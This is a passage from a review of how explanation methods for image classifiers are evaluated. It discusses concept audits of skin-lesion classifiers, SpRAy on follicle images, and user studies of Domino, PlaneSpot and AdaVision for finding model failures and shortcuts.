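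One of these classifiers showed that an answer key can be wrong. It was meant to detect a bluish-white veil over the mole, so it was trained to separate images with high veil scores from images with low ones. But only 41 of 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more, and the two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in blood vessels. The audit found that the classifier responded mainly to vessels and pigmentation. That was probably true, but the audit failed the test because the answer key listed "veil". TCAV passed because its example images came from the same flawed scores.

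The researchers then built 16 new classifiers from pairs of images that differed in one feature and were closely matched on the other six. The audit identified the intended feature in all 16 classifiers, while TCAV identified it in 11. The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so these had no real target. Four of them would still have passed as pigmentation detectors under the researchers' rule, so that rule alone could not exclude false alarms.

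In the audit of 21 melanoma classifiers, turning up the pigmentation control raised the melanoma score in every one. But the control also changed other features, and no dermatologist examined the generated images. Nobody had to discover an unknown shortcut either, because the seven features were listed in advance.

Achara and colleagues tested their method for comparing heat maps on *Waterbirds*, chest X-rays, and images of faces, skin and tissue. Their tool groups images with similar maps, so it can show that a model uses different regions in different images. The groups helped find sets of images where the model made many errors, but a person still has to name the attribute. The researchers judged the results by error rates and by covering up regions, so they didn't test whether an inspector would understand the maps.

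In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025), the classifier decides whether a photograph is private or public. The tool has one AI model describe the photograph and another reduce the description to tags, such as "woman" or "license". It then removes up to three tags at a time from the photograph's numerical representation $x$:

$$\hat{x} = x - e_c$$

where $e_c$ is the direction that represents the removed tags. If the answer changes from private to public, those tags become the explanation. Baia and Cavallaro used the tool to uncover a bias in the themes of a widely used dataset. They found the bias themselves, and they scored the explanations with automatic measures, such as how often removing tags changes the answer and whether an image tagger also detects those tags.

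Canizales and colleagues call their concept explanations "helpful, user-friendly". Their evidence is that a few short explanations cover most of the images and apply to new ones. This doesn't show whether a person could use the explanations to find a shortcut.

In the 2026 reproducibility study, the people looking for shortcuts were the researchers, who already knew the answers. They used SpRAy to sort the follicle images by the network's apparent strategy. Of the images they placed in the two rare groups, 76% and 63% belonged there. These errors also made the repair less effective. When the researchers retrained the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, its average accuracy across the four groups rose from 72.5% to 82.7% with the true groups, but only to 76.1% with the groups from SpRAy.

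Repair with counterfactual images reached 83.9% without needing the groups. But an AI model judged those images, so the result doesn't show whether a biologist would judge them equally well.

### Practitioners looking for faults nobody planted

Two studies asked outsiders to search unmodified data or models for faults, and both had a simple comparison condition. Neither tested heat maps or concept explanations.

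In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues asked 15 computer science students to describe where a model fails. The model detects objects in everyday photographs, and the researchers planted no faults in it. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, two algorithms that look for similar images on which the model makes many errors, and the others were random samples of the model's mistakes.

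Without a planted fault, the researchers had no known correct answer, so they tested the students' descriptions of the model's failures. If a student wrote that the model misses broccoli on pizza, the researchers looked for more photographs of broccoli on pizza and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object.

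| What students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random mistakes. The percentages leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers could not find enough matching photographs to test them.

Even when a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, it was correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for the algorithms' groups overall. The algorithms select the model's mistakes, so a group can contain many failures on photographs of pizza with broccoli even if the model handles most such photographs well. Students also saw different patterns in the same photographs, and all three who looked at a group gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

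This scoring method would also suit explanations of real models, since it checks a person's claim without needing a planted answer. But it can't count faults that everyone missed, and knowing where a model fails doesn't show which feature misled it.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that lets people choose their own test images. It takes a description such as "stop sign", finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion, and runs the vision model on them. The user marks the failures, and the tool looks for more pictures like them. A language model suggests what to try next.

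Forty people with graduate-level training tested strong models for image classification, object detection and captioning. Each spent 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same time with a plain image search, testing different categories with each. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve people found at least two distinct kinds of fault with AdaVision, compared with one person using the plain search.

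Some of the faults participants found were natural shortcuts. A leading classifier associated kitchen countertops with microwaves and witch hats with cauldrons, and it gave those labels even when the objects weren't in the picture. Participants found these links by testing the model, without an explanation of how it worked. But they knew their job was to find failures, so the study doesn't show what people notice when they aren't looking for any.

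*Follicles* would be a good dataset for testing explanations on a natural shortcut, because the correct criterion and the size of every follicle are known. Researchers could give biologists who haven't heard about the size problem either concept explanations or a sorted grid of plain images, then ask them to write down what the network uses.
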